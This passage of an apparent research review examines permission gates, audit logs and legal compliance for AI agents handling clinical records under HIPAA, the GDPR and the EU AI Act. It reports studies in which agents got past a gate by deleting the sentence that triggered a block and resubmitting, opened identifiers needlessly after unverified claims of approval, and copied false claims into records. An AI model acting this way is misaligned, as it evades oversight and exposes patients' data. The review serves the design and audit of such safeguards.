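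The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the runs that contained one, whether or not they went on to make an error, and 58% of the false statements cited it as their source. The rules could confirm that the document was real and concerned the right patient, but not that its author had named the correct side.

A false entry in the record can itself breach the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate, and it can also make later checks give the wrong result. Suppose an outside letter wrongly states that the patient has authorised the release of their psychotherapy notes, and the agent copies this into the record. If the gate relies on that field, it will allow the next request for the notes. To prevent this, the authorisation test should accept only a signed document or an entry by a named member of staff, and never a field that the agent can fill in.

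Between 64% and 68% of the blocks were unnecessary. About half of the rules' mistaken blocks came from a single default, which rejected any claim about a task's status that no rule covered. A fail-closed design makes such mistakes when its list of permits is incomplete. Here they did little harm, because the agent could revise a blocked entry, and the share of tasks completed correctly did not measurably fall. But in 24% of the runs where the gate had rightly blocked something, a serious error still got through, sometimes because the agent deleted the sentence that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest.

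### Do checks make agents less useful?

Studies outside medicine disagree on how well per-action checks work. Reddy and colleagues raised an older model's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0% with four simple checks. Nearly all of the gain came from one check, on whether a customer could cancel a booking, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another was right only 5% of the time. A set of checks can therefore perform well on average even if one of them mostly blocks valid calls, so a clinic should measure each check separately.

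*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* used the same family of customer-service tasks and found no significant effect from its gates. Reddy and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for such differences, which is that checks help when the underlying tool would carry out a forbidden call and add little when the tool already refuses it. If a hospital's record system properly enforces staff roles, a gate that repeats the role test will change nothing. A gate is useful there for tests the record system lacks, such as whether a particular task needs a particular document.

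Sankar and colleagues found that success across five models fell modestly, from 72.7% to 68.9% when the gate only refused calls, and to 70.9% when it also explained why, a change too small to distinguish from chance. In a second experiment, they gave agents permission only to read, and success on legitimate tasks dropped from 53.1% to 12.5% because many of the tasks required the agent to change something. The gate worked correctly in both experiments, but the permissions matched the work less well in the second.

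### Architectures proposed in 2026

Several proposals describe complete systems around the gate, and few have measurements that bear on clinical use.

Tallam's design limits the permissions that agents can delegate. When a doctor asks one agent to prepare a referral and that agent hands part of the job to another, no step can pass on more permissions than it received. The second agent has only the permissions common to every step, so an agent cannot gain access by routing a request through a more privileged one. In Tallam's tests of the decision component, which involved no live agent, this limit held in every trial.

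*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which also tracks how information passes between agents. Suppose one agent reads the psychotherapy notes and passes a paragraph to a second agent, which emails it to the insurer. A gate that checks only the second agent's history would allow the email. FORGE's rules can refer to what the first agent read, so the gate could block it.

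Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, argue that organisations should write each rule once, as a versioned document with a responsible owner, and derive from that document the gate, the tests and the conditions for calling in a person. Someone could then trace any blocked action back to the version of the rule that blocked it. They include a worked specification for a clinical decision support agent, but their prototype, which is still in development, handles data pipelines.

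*HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* (Dhiman, 2026) comes closest to the clinic's problem. One of its five designs places a layer between the record system and the model that limits each request to the minimum necessary records and removes identifiers where the task allows. The design also treats the assistant's search index as PHI, since the index contains a transformed copy of the charts. Dhiman illustrates the designs with a worked example but does not test them, so the false-allow and false-deny rates of such a layer are unknown.

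## What does an audit log prove?

A clinic can find out how often its gate errs only if it records what the gate did. An audit log is a record of who or what accessed or changed data, when, and for what stated purpose. In a newsletter, HHS (2017) describes audit trails as covering the activity of application processes as well as users, which would include both the referral agent and the nurse who started it.

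### What the law requires organisations to record

Under HIPAA's Security Rule, keeping a log and reading it are separate duties. An organisation must have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic PHI (§ 164.312(b)), and it must regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports (§ 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D)). The rule does not specify which fields a log must contain or how often someone must read it (eCFR, *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*). According to EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026), the rule has stayed largely the same since 2003.

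Even so, the old wording fits agents fairly well. Section 164.312(a), in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, limits access to persons "or software programs" with access rights, and requires a unique name or number for tracking each user's identity. An agent that uses a nurse's login defeats the purpose, because nobody can later tell the nurse's actions from the agent's.

HIPAA's six-year retention period, in § 164.316(b)(2)(i), covers written policies and any action, activity or assessment that the Security Rule requires an organisation to document. It doesn't mention raw audit logs, so the requirement to keep them for six years is less definite than people often say. A report of each monthly log review fits the rule's description better than the millions of entries behind it. Many organisations keep the entries for six years anyway, which is prudent because HHS has six years from a violation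 to begin penalty proceedings.

Patients have a right to an accounting of disclosures, a list of the times the organisation released their PHI in the previous six years. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Accounting of disclosures of protected health information* (2020) requires each entry to include the date, the recipient, a brief description of the information and a brief statement of the purpose. Disclosures for treatment, payment and operations are excluded, so a patient could receive an empty list after a complete cardiology referral. The agent's reads are uses, not disclosures. The summary for the cardiologist is treatment, the one for the insurer is payment, and the stored copy will usually count as operations. An email sent to a stranger by mistake belongs on the list because no exclusion covers it.

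Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations Accounting of Disclosures of Protected Health Information* reproduces the explanation HHS gave for the main exclusion when it wrote the rule. HHS thought that patients expect their information to go to those who treat them and those who pay, so the extra detail would not justify the burden. Congress disagreed in part and in 2009 told HHS to include such disclosures when they are made through an electronic health record. HHS then proposed letting patients see who had opened their electronic records (Federal Register, 2011), but did not adopt the proposal.

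The GDPR requires controllers to demonstrate that they comply with its data protection principles (Article 5(2)). Article 30 requires a register of processing activities that lists purposes, categories of people and data, recipients and, where possible, deletion periods. The register describes kinds of processing rather than individual accesses, so a clinic could keep it perfectly and still be unable to tell a patient who opened their chart.

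In *Pankki S* (C-579/21, June 2023), a customer of a Finnish bank who had also worked there wanted to know which colleagues had looked at the customer's data. The EU Court of Justice held that the right of access covers the dates and purposes of such consultations. It covers the names of employees who acted on the bank's instructions only if the person needs them to exercise their rights, and the employees' rights must be weighed too. The European Health Data Space regulation goes further for the records it covers. Once its patient rights take effect, patients will be able to see who accessed which of their data, and when.

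Article 12 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers, and organisations that use the systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk systems include software that triages emergency patients and AI in medical devices that need outside certification, but probably not an agent that only drafts referral letters.

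The Act's original timetable applied these duties to triage software from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The duties for medical devices have not begun under either timetable. A hospital that uses triage software should confirm which timetable is in force, because under the original it already has to keep logs.

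### One entry, field by field

Suppose the agent sends its summary to the cardiologist at 10:42 and the gate writes the entry below. The third column assumes the logging software works correctly.

| Field | Entry | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | referral-agent 3.1 | The request used this agent's credentials | Whether another program had the credentials |
| User | Nurse J. Park | The session began under Park's login | Whether Park was at the keyboard and wanted this |
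| Patient | Record 58213 | The request named this record | Whether everything in the record is about this patient |
| Data category | Medications, diagnoses, heart tracing | The agent selected these fields | Whether the free text contains anything else |
| Stated purpose | Treatment, referral order 7741 | The order existed and was open | Whether the message served that order |
| Rule version | Recipient test, version 12 | The gate ran this version | Whether version 12 states the law correctly |
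| Facts relied on | Order 7741 names Dr Lindqvist; directory gives this address | The order and the directory contained this at 10:42 | Whether the order and the directory were right |
| Verdict | Allow | The test returned 0 | Whether the action was lawful |
| Override | None | Nobody used the gate's override | Whether anyone went around the gate |

Such an entry is useful mainly because an auditor can repeat the check. If the clinic has kept version 12 and the recorded facts are complete, running the test again must return 0. A different answer means the gate malfunctioned or someone changed the entry. Repeating the check provides strong evidence about the gate's calculation, but it requires the rule version and the facts, the two fields designers are most likely to omit. Without them, an auditor in March would test December's action against March's directory. Wu and Konstantinidis avoid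 this problem by giving every fact a start and an end time, so a program can check each action against the facts in force when it happened.

Repeating the check cannot correct a wrong input. If the nurse opened order 7741 for the wrong patient, the test returns 0 every time. The stated purpose is the field with the least support, because the only evidence for it is the order number.

When a log entry records an approval, it should show whether the gate found that approval in the clinic's records or the user only claimed it. Lee and colleagues told three models, without evidence, that all tool calls had already been approved. Under ordinary or strict instructions, the models then opened identifiers needlessly in 43% to 76% of trials, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% when the user just asked the clinical question. An entry that only read "approved" would accurately record what the user said, but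 it would mislead later readers into thinking the approval had been verified.

The entry also doesn't prove that the cardiologist received anything. If the gate writes the entry before it runs the tool, a crash in between leaves a record of a message that never went out. Writing the entry afterwards is worse, because a crash can then leave a sent message unrecorded. The safer design writes one entry before the action and another with the result, and blocks the action if the first write fails.

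No entry can prove that nothing happened elsewhere. The transcription agent that joined the Ontario physicians' meeting would have left no trace in a log attached to the health record. A clinic can narrow this gap by comparing two independent logs. Let $L_{\text{record}}$ be the agent's accesses according to the record system and $L_{\text{gate}}$ those that the gate allowed. Any access in

$$L_{\text{record}} \setminus L_{\text{gate}}$$

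reached the record system without passing the gate. This finds agents that bypass the gate to reach a system with its own log. It can't find a channel that nobody logs.

### Making changes to the log visible

A log is poor evidence if the person under suspicion can edit it. Hash chains, which Haber and Stornetta described in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), make later changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short number called a digest. Each digest in the chain is calculated from the new entry $e_k$ and the previous digest:

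$$d_k = H(d_{k-1}, e_k)$$

The last digest therefore depends on every entry before it. As a small example, let each entry have a three-digit code $e_k$, and let *H* be the remainder when $7d_{k-1} + e_k$ is divided by 1,000. The chain starts from $d_0 = 100$. Later, an employee changes entry 2 to "reads allergy list" (code 301) to hide that the agent read the psychotherapy notes.

| Entry | Code | Original digest | Digest after the change |
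|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads medication list | 412 | 112 | 112 |
| 2. Agent reads psychotherapy notes | 275 (changed to 301) | 59 | 85 |
| 3. Agent sends summary | 638 | 51 | 233 |

For entry 1, 7 × 100 + 412 is 1,112, which leaves 112. An auditor who recalculates the chain after the change ends with 233 instead of 51. With such a simple function, the employee could adjust the third entry to bring the final value back to 51. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest.

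The chain doesn't help if the employee controls the whole log and replaces all the digests. The sequence 112, 85, 233 is consistent, so others can detect the change only if one of them has a copy of the original 51. The clinic therefore has to send its latest digest regularly to a party outside its administrators' control, such as an external auditor. If it does so every hour, someone can still rewrite or delete the last hour's entries without detection.

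Schneier and Kelsey, in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), proposed authenticating each log entry with a secret key, then replacing the key and destroying the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine at noon therefore cannot forge the morning's entries. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), reduced the amount of data needed to check a log. For a log of 80 million events, proving that one event is present could take 800 megabytes with a simple chain of hashes, but 3 kilobytes with their tree of hashes.

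These methods protect entries only from the moment the system writes them. If an entry was false when written, the chain can show only that nobody has altered it since, and an action that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain. Destroying the entire log is easy to notice, but the chain can't restore it. Wu and Konstantinidis's checker assumes a complete, unchangeable log and a database of true facts. Hash chains help only with the assumption that the log is unchangeable, and only by revealing changes after they occur.

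### Logs that nobody read

In several enforcement cases, the organization kept a log but nobody reviewed it. Memorial Healthcare System, which ran six hospitals in Florida, paid $5.5 million to settle one such case in 2017, according to HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017). Someone had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office every day from April 2011 to April 2012, affecting 80,000 people. Memorial had not regularly reviewed its activity records, although its risk analyses had identified this as a risk from 2007 to 2012.

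Even a light review would probably have reached this account. If a reviewer reads a random share *s* of the entries and an intruder makes *k* accesses, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one is

$$1 - (1-s)^k$$

With *s* = 1% and one access a day for a year, the chance is about 97%, though the reviewer would still have to recognise that the owner of the login had left. For a single improper look the chance is 1%, so random sampling can catch persistent intruders but will rarely catch a colleague who looks once out of curiosity.

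At Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State, the log correctly identified the users. The Hospitalist (2023) reported that 23 emergency department security guards had allegedly used their own logins to open the records of 419 patients without a job-related purpose. According to HHS, the hospital paid $240,000 and agreed to update its policies and train its staff. A role test would have been better than any log here because it would have kept the guards out of the treatment notes.

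The BayCare case in Florida shows both the value and the limits of a log. MLO's *$800,000 HIPAA settlement* (2025) reports that in 2018 a patient complained that a stranger had photographs of her printed records and a video of someone scrolling through them on a screen. According to HHS, investigators traced the access to the credentials of a non-clinical former staff member of a doctor's practice. The credentials identified an account but not the person holding the phone, and no health record system logs photos or videos taken with a phone. BayCare paid $800,000 in 2025 and accepted two years of monitoring. Its alleged violations included failing to regularly review activity records.

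These were settlements, so they do not establish that the hospitals broke the law. The BayCare agreement, published by HHS, contains no admission of liability and no concession that BayCare had complied. HHS did make formal findings against Warby Parker, an eyeglass retailer, and imposed a $1.5 million penalty in February 2025. Attackers had used stolen passwords to enter customer accounts, and one of the three violations was again a failure to review system activity. Fisher (2026), in *Record Access Remains an Issue*, wrote that the pace of settlements had slowed significantly over a year and a half, and that the newest, from August 2026, concerned a patient's right to obtain records.

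European authorities have penalised the same failure. The Dutch regulator fined Haga Hospital in The Hague €460,000 in 2019 after dozens of staff opened a celebrity's record without needing to. It found that the hospital did not check its logs often enough and lacked two-factor login. A court later reduced the fine to €350,000.

A hospital with no usable log is in a worse position. In *I v. Finland* (2008), a hospital nurse who was also treated there for HIV suspected that colleagues had read the file. The system showed only the five most recent consultations, identified the department but not the person, and deleted this information once the file returned to the archive. The Finnish courts rejected the nurse's claim for lack of proof. The European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had violated the right to private life, because the nurse should not have lost for lack of records that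 the hospital had failed to keep.

### Finding the improper entries

Staff at a large hospital can't read every log entry, so researchers have looked for ways to set aside the ordinary ones. Fabbri and LeFevre, in *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), observed that a hospital's database usually contains the reason for an access. If Alice has an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why he opened her record. Their program searches for chains of data connecting the user to the patient, such as an appointment, a prescription or a note written by a colleague on the same team. It learns the common patterns from the data, and infers which people work as a team from who tends to open the same charts.

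The method explained over 94% of accesses in data from the University of Michigan Health System. One of its explanations is that the user had opened the same record before. This accounts for many accesses, but it also means that an improper access can explain later ones by the same user. A user's first access to a patient's record is therefore the harder and more important case. The follow-up, *Explaining Accesses to Electronic Medical Records Using Diagnosis Information* (2013), added the link between diagnoses and departments, so that a cancer nurse's access to a chemotherapy patient's record counts as explained even without an appointment. This doubled the number of first accesses that the system could explain.

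If 94% of accesses could also be explained for an agent that makes 2,000 a day, 120 would remain unexplained, and reviewing them at three minutes each would take six hours. An unexplained access may still be proper, because the database may not record the reason for it, as when a doctor asks a colleague for advice in the corridor. Improper accesses can also be among those with an explanation. For example, Dr Dave may have an appointment with Alice but read about her divorce out of curiosity.

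The second weakness is more serious for agents. A referral agent opens a chart only after someone has given it a referral, so nearly every chart it opens has an explanation. The method would also have to explain why the agent opened a particular document in that chart, by connecting the document to the task. For a cardiology referral, a diagnosis of heart failure could explain reading last month's heart scan, but nothing would explain reading the psychotherapy notes.

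In *Using Statistical and Machine Learning to Help Institutions Detect Suspicious Access to Electronic Health Records* (2011), Boxwala and colleagues had privacy officers label 1,291 accesses as suspicious or appropriate and trained two statistical models on them. They then tested the models on 58 accesses that the hospital had separately investigated and found improper. The better model flagged 79% of these, and the simpler method used for comparison flagged none. The hospital had already found these 58 cases, so the models could flag a smaller share of better-hidden snooping.

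Reviewers also need to decide which violations to look at first. Wu and Konstantinidis score them by volume (how many records), duration (the time between the first and last violation in the period) and breadth (how many data fields). They convert each measure *M* to a score between 0 and 1, then multiply the three scores:

$$S(M) = 1 - e^{-M/\alpha}, \qquad \text{magnitude} = S_V^{w_V}\, S_T^{w_T}\, S_B^{w_B}$$

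Here α sets how quickly a score rises, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The formula correctly puts the Memorial intruder near the top. But someone who opens one celebrity's chart once has a duration of zero, so $S_T$ is zero. If duration has any weight, the whole magnitude is then zero, however sensitive the chart. A clinic that ranked its reviews this way would never reach this case, which random sampling also misses.

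Reviewing audit logs seems worthwhile when someone acts on the findings. HIPAA Journal described two organisations where routine log audits uncovered staff snooping, but in both it had gone on for more than 12 months. Jiang, Bai and Culbertson (2022) tested a quicker response at a large academic medical centre, where monitoring software had flagged 444 employees for unauthorised access. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them. Four (2%) did it again, compared with 90 of the 225 (40%) who received no email. A warning may work on people because they fear for their jobs. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to correct the permission or test that allowed the access.

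### The log is another copy of the chart

A detailed log is itself sensitive. An entry such as "psychotherapy notes, access refused" reveals that the patient has been in therapy, even though the gate blocked access to the notes. Language model logs can reveal far more, because a prompt may contain whole pages of the chart. Dhiman counts these logs among the new copies of PHI that AI systems create in easily overlooked places, and warns that organisations often leave them out of their breach response plans.

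Dhiman recommends that auditors be able to reconstruct who accessed which PHI through the AI system, including the prompts and retrieved documents, which logging designs often omit. Dhiman also recommends disabling or redacting the logging of prompts and responses that contain PHI, and keeping logs only briefly. A clinic can't fully follow both recommendations. Once it deletes a prompt, it can no longer establish exactly what the agent saw, but keeping every prompt for six years creates a second health record that no clinician needs.

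Splitting the log into access entries and full prompts resolves much of the conflict. An access entry needs only references, such as "medication list, version 14", because the record system already holds the contents. The clinic can keep those entries for years and delete the full prompts after perhaps 30 days, unless an investigation is under way. But if a complaint arrives in the third month, an auditor can see which documents the agent opened but not how it combined them.

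The hash chain needs the same separation. If patient details are part of the chained entries, removing them later, as the storage limitation principle can require, breaks the chain. The clinic can put only a digest of the details in the chain and store the details elsewhere. It should mix a random secret number into each digest, because otherwise anyone could hash all the clinic's record numbers and see which one matches. Once the clinic deletes the details and the secret number, the chain still verifies, and the remaining digest is of no practical use for identifying the patient.

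Access to the log needs to be restricted and logged too. A privacy officer investigating one complaint does not need to search every patient's history, and an agent does not need to read the log unless its job is to review it. The log also holds data about staff, including when each nurse was working and how quickly, so a European hospital needs a legal basis for monitoring them and should not use the log to rank their productivity.

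## If every check passes, has the law been obeyed?

A regulator could find that the clinic broke the law even if the gate allowed only actions that passed, nobody altered a log entry, and an auditor who reran a year of tests got the logged answer every time. Compliance depends on how regulators and courts apply the law to what happened, and the clinic's formulas don't bind them.

### How an action can pass and still be unlawful

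The formula may misstate the rule. If engineers rely on the mistaken summary that treatment is exempt from HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, they will build a gate that lets a nurse or an agent open any patient's whole chart. A computer-checked proof like the one by Sankar and colleagues wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it compares the program with the formula, not with HIPAA. Having two people encode the clause separately and compare their answers on invented cases helps find errors they don't share, but both may have learned the same wrong summary.

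The facts a check relies on may be false, as when a clerk attaches a referral order to the record of another patient with the same name. Requiring a second identifier, such as a date of birth, prevents most of these mix-ups. Acting on an outdated fact is occasionally lawful. Under § 164.508(b)(2), a revoked authorisation becomes defective only once the organisation knows about the revocation, so a disclosure can be lawful while the patient's letter revoking it is still in the post.

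Data may also leave by a route the gate doesn't control, as when a doctor pastes a discharge letter into a chatbot on a personal phone. Blocking the chatbot on the hospital's network doesn't affect the phone. An approved tool that works equally well would probably prevent more of this, but only management can decide to provide one.

More than one law may apply to the same action. Suppose the clinic runs a federally funded addiction programme, and the patient's medication list includes methadone from that programme. Methadone can disturb the heart's rhythm, so the cardiologist needs to know about it, and HIPAA permits the disclosure without authorisation. But separate federal rules for addiction treatment records, 42 CFR part 2, generally require the patient's written consent even when the disclosure is for treatment. A gate that tests only for HIPAA would send the summary unlawfully. In principle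 the repair is easy, because an action then has to be in the permitted set of every law *k*:

$$A(h) = \bigcap_k A_k(h)$$

The hard part is knowing which laws belong on the list. The gate gives no warning about a law that nobody has added.

Per-action checks don't cover the organisation's own duties. A hospital could violate HIPAA by failing to analyse its risks, even if every action its AI took was lawful, so managers have to track such duties separately.

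### The Royal Free and Streams

A hospital can also choose the wrong legal basis for a whole project. Every check that relies on the basis then repeats the mistake.

In September 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, signed an agreement with Google under which the AI company DeepMind would process about 1.6 million partial records of patients who had come for treatment in the previous five years. DeepMind used the records to test Streams, an app that reviews test results for signs of acute kidney injury and alerts a clinician. AI-powered alerts were planned for later. The hospital's legal basis was implied consent for direct care, which means that patients who accept treatment also accept that those treating them will see their records.

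A gate would have flagged little in the transfer. The hospital had a contract with the recipient. Suleyman and King (2017) write in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* that DeepMind acted on the hospital's instructions throughout, and that nobody raised a problem with the safety or security of the data. *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017), a press release from medConfidential, the campaign group that had complained to the regulators, quotes a consultant to the project who had defended it on the radio. The consultant said that the data were encrypted end to end and managed to a standard most hospital trusts didn't reach. If the purpose field had read "direct care" and the consent field "implied", those checks would have passed too.

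The purpose was wrong, however. *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016), a letter from the National Data Guardian, who advises England's health service on confidentiality, held that developing new technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will provide it. Implied consent was therefore not an appropriate basis for sharing the information. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the hospital had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998, the UK law that preceded the GDPR. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) says patients would not reasonably have expected this use of their information, and the hospital should have been far more open about it.

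Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law* summarises the ICO's other criticisms. The hospital had not shown that it needed to provide 1.6 million records, and it had not assessed the effect on privacy before the project began. Better checks might have helped with both. A limit on records per transfer would have sent the request to a person, and a gate that required an impact assessment on file would have stopped the project until somebody wrote one. But the 1998 Act didn't make such assessments compulsory, so a gate that encoded only that law would not have required one.

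The law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* points out that most of the criticisms would have applied equally if the hospital had built and tested the app itself instead of using a supplier. The hospital needed a valid legal basis regardless of who ran the software.

The ICO required the hospital to provide a proper legal basis, an impact assessment and an independent audit, but imposed no fine. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit in 2018 and argued that a disclosure breaches confidence only if it would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. The National Data Guardian (2018) rejected this, holding that the test should be what patients reasonably expect. After two years of investigation, experts who agreed on the facts still disagreed about what counts as a breach of confidence. Caldicott reported in *Data driven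 innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use* that the ICO closed the case in July 2019, when the hospital had completed the required actions.

Patients then sued Google and DeepMind as a group for misusing their private information. The Court of Appeal dismissed the claim in December 2024, according to Pitt-Payne and Kosmin (2024), who represented the patients. The judges did not approve the transfer. They said such group claims will always be very difficult, because whether someone has a reasonable expectation of privacy depends on that person's circumstances. A gate has the same problem, because a single rule about what 1.6 million patients expect will be wrong for some of them.

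### A correct test that became wrong overnight

At the Royal Free, the legal basis was unsound from the start. A test can also be legally accurate at first and later become inaccurate, even if the code doesn't change.

One example is the rule on reproductive health care mentioned earlier, which HHS published in April 2024 after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. HHS explains that the rule barred organisations from disclosing PHI to help investigate or punish anyone for the mere act of seeking, obtaining, providing or facilitating such care, if the care was lawful. Anyone requesting records for law enforcement, court proceedings, health oversight or a coroner's work had to sign an attestation that the purpose was not prohibited. Organisations had to comply by 23 December 2024. According to HHS (2024), some had asked for an extra 12 to 18 months, partly because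 they needed to change their software.

Carmen Purl, a doctor who owns a clinic in Texas, sued over the rule. On 18 June 2025, in *Purl v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk vacated most of it, holding that it unlawfully limited state public health laws and exceeded the authority Congress had given HHS. The ruling allowed no time to remove the attestation test, which some organisations had wanted more than a year to add.

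For those six months, the correct test also depended on who was running it. National Law Review's *Federal Court Strikes Down HIPAA Reproductive Health Care Privacy Rule* (2025) notes that an earlier December 2024 injunction had protected only Purl.

| Period | Could HHS enforce the attestation duty against Purl's clinic? | Against other organisations? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 23 December 2024 | No | No |
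| 23 December 2024 to 17 June 2025 | No | Yes |
| From 18 June 2025 | No | No |

Two cities and a doctors' group tried to defend the rule on appeal but gave up, and the Fifth Circuit (2025) dismissed the appeal on 10 September. It was sensible for a clinic to keep the old code ready over the summer in case a higher court revived the rule.

A clinic that kept enforcing the test risked being in contempt of court if it refused to obey a state court's order for lack of an attestation. Refusing a police request for the same reason would seldom violate HIPAA, which permits most disclosures but doesn't require them.

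Removing everything connected with the 2024 rule would also have been a mistake, because the court left in place some changes to privacy notices, mainly for organisations that hold addiction treatment records (Leloudis, 2025, *Final Update on the 2024 HIPAA Final Rule Regarding Reproductive Health*). The vacated wording was still in the printed regulations in September 2025, so a language model that translated them faithfully into checks would have produced a test for a duty that no longer existed.

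Giving each test a start and end date works for scheduled amendments, like those of November 2026, but it doesn't solve this problem, because nobody knew the end date in advance. The clinic needs someone who follows court decisions and can switch off a test the same day. Kumar and Jha list procedures for changing and retiring rules among the practices that mature engineering fields have and AI specifications lack. Even with good procedures, an audit can mislead. If an auditor reruns the tests in force in March 2025, a disclosure without an attestation fails, although HHS can no longer penalise it.

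The case also shows how far apart two competent readings can be. HHS argued that the ban covered only disclosures made in response to a request, while the judge held that it covered all disclosures for a prohibited purpose. For care that was lawful, the two tests for a violation are

$$\text{HHS: } \text{request}(h,a) \land \text{prohibited}(u) \qquad\qquad \text{Court: } \text{prohibited}(u)$$

where *u* is the purpose. The disagreement was partly about grammar. The rule referred to "the covered entity or business associate that received the request", and the judge read the last four words as describing only the business associate. HHS's own published explanation supported the judge. It said that the rule did not permit a report of child abuse based solely on a parent seeking reproductive care for a child, and such a report need not follow any request. An engineer who had followed the position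 HHS took in court would have encoded a reading that the judge rejected.

The judge's reading may not be final either. Law360's case page, *Purl v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, reports that experts on mandatory reporting think the ruling misreads doctors' duties to report abuse.

### Can code express an open-ended rule?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general rules always leave some cases open, which he called open texture. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Better drafting can't remove every unclear case, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the others. The term "direct care" is also open-textured. A doctor reading a blood result is providing direct care, but a company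 testing software that may one day read blood results is an unclear case until someone with authority decides.

Several legal scholars conclude that code can't replace such rules. Koops and Leenes, in *Privacy regulation cannot be hardcoded* (2014), considered whether the draft GDPR's duty of data protection by design meant building the law's requirements into software. They identified five complications and concluded that it would be more productive to foster the right mindset in the people who develop and run systems. Hildebrandt, in *Code-driven law* (2020), objects that code fixes one interpretation in advance, whereas written law lets people argue in court that a rule means something else in their case. Bamberger, in *Technologies of Compliance* (2010), argues that programmers who turn legal duties into software have to interpret them, and that company managers who see only the results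 may not realise that anyone made a choice.

Koops and Leenes's argument is persuasive against encoding the whole of data protection law, but weaker against a gate that enforces selected clauses and refers the rest to people. A computer could evaluate most of the conditions in HIPAA's disclosure clauses after modest design work. Design could also partly answer Hildebrandt's objection. A patient who can see which rule blocked a request, and can ask a person to reconsider, is better able to contest the decision than one who is told only that the system won't allow it.

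Bamberger's concern is harder to answer. The encryption and certified standards that defenders of Streams cited were real, but they probably made it easier to overlook that nobody had established a legal basis. A dashboard showing that every test passed could have the same effect on a hospital's board.

Formal logic can help apply a legal term once a court has settled its meaning. *PriCL* (Backes, Bendun and colleagues, 2015) presents a framework for reasoning about privacy cases. It stores each case as a decision, the circumstances, the court, and a tree of the reasons. Some reasons refer to earlier cases, and others are the judge's own assessments, for example that a piece of information counts as private in the circumstances. A program can then apply these assessments to similar cases, taking account of which courts' decisions are binding on others. The framework does not derive the assessments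 itself, because Backes and colleagues consider that human step to be beyond formal logic.

The dispute over Streams would have been a hard test for PriCL, which assumes that a judge has specified which differences a precedent allows. No judge had done so here. Linklaters relied largely on a case from 2000, which concerned anonymised information and was decided before the Human Rights Act came into force, while the National Data Guardian relied on later cases. Whether the older case still applied depended on how much those differences mattered.

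Supporters of "rules as code" want governments to reduce this uncertainty themselves. *Cracking the Code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), written for the OECD, describes governments publishing an official machine-readable version of a rule alongside the text. If HHS had published the 2024 rule this way, hospitals would have known whether the ban required a request. But official code would not have protected the rule in court, or even guaranteed that judges would accept HHS's reading of it. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, federal judges decide for themselves what a statute means and don't defer to an agency's interpretation.

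### Staying well inside the law

Engineers also reply that a gate can enforce a rule strict enough to comply with the law wherever a court draws the boundary, so it does not need to locate that boundary exactly. The clinic may not know whether testing a new app counts as care, but it can forbid the use of identifiable records in any test until a lawyer approves the legal basis in writing.

Let $L(h)$ again be the set of actions the law permits. Where the law is vague, nobody knows this set exactly, but lawyers can often identify a smaller set $L_{\text{sure}}(h)$ of actions that are lawful on every plausible reading. If

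$$A(h) \subseteq L_{\text{sure}}(h) \subseteq L(h)$$

then every action the gate allows is lawful, and no court has to define "care" first. This is a good answer to open texture when the rule is a prohibition. It would have kept the Royal Free out of trouble, at some cost. The National Data Guardian accepted that developing and testing new technology might require identifiable data at some stages, and a strict rule would have delayed that work.

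The method depends on lawyers anticipating the plausible readings. Before the SCHUFA judgment, many of them would have said that a company that only calculates a score makes no decision about anyone. The "sure" set can also be nearly empty. For example, it may be hard to name any useful action that satisfies a duty to process data "fairly" on every reading.

The reply fails where the law also requires action. Let $R_{\text{poss}}(h)$ contain every action that the law requires on at least one plausible reading. To be safe on all readings, the gate must satisfy

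$$R_{\text{poss}}(h) \subseteq A(h) \subseteq L_{\text{sure}}(h)$$

Making a constraint stricter cannot ensure compliance when the same action may be both required and forbidden. Purl argued that the 2024 rule had put the clinic in that position. Texas law requires anyone with reasonable cause to believe that a child has suffered abuse to report it immediately. Suppose a nurse at such a clinic suspected abuse because a child was pregnant. Under HHS's reading, the 2024 rule did not apply to the report. Under the judge's reading, the clinic would first have had to work out whether the rule allowed it. Blocking the report would have risked breaking state law, and allowing it would have risked breaking HIPAA.

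HIPAA alone rarely creates this conflict. According to HHS, the Privacy Rule requires disclosure only to patients who request access to their records or an accounting of disclosures, and to HHS when it investigates compliance. A gate that allows these disclosures can therefore block too much and still nearly always comply with HIPAA. Other laws add far more disclosure requirements, including state reporting duties, court orders and the ban on information blocking.

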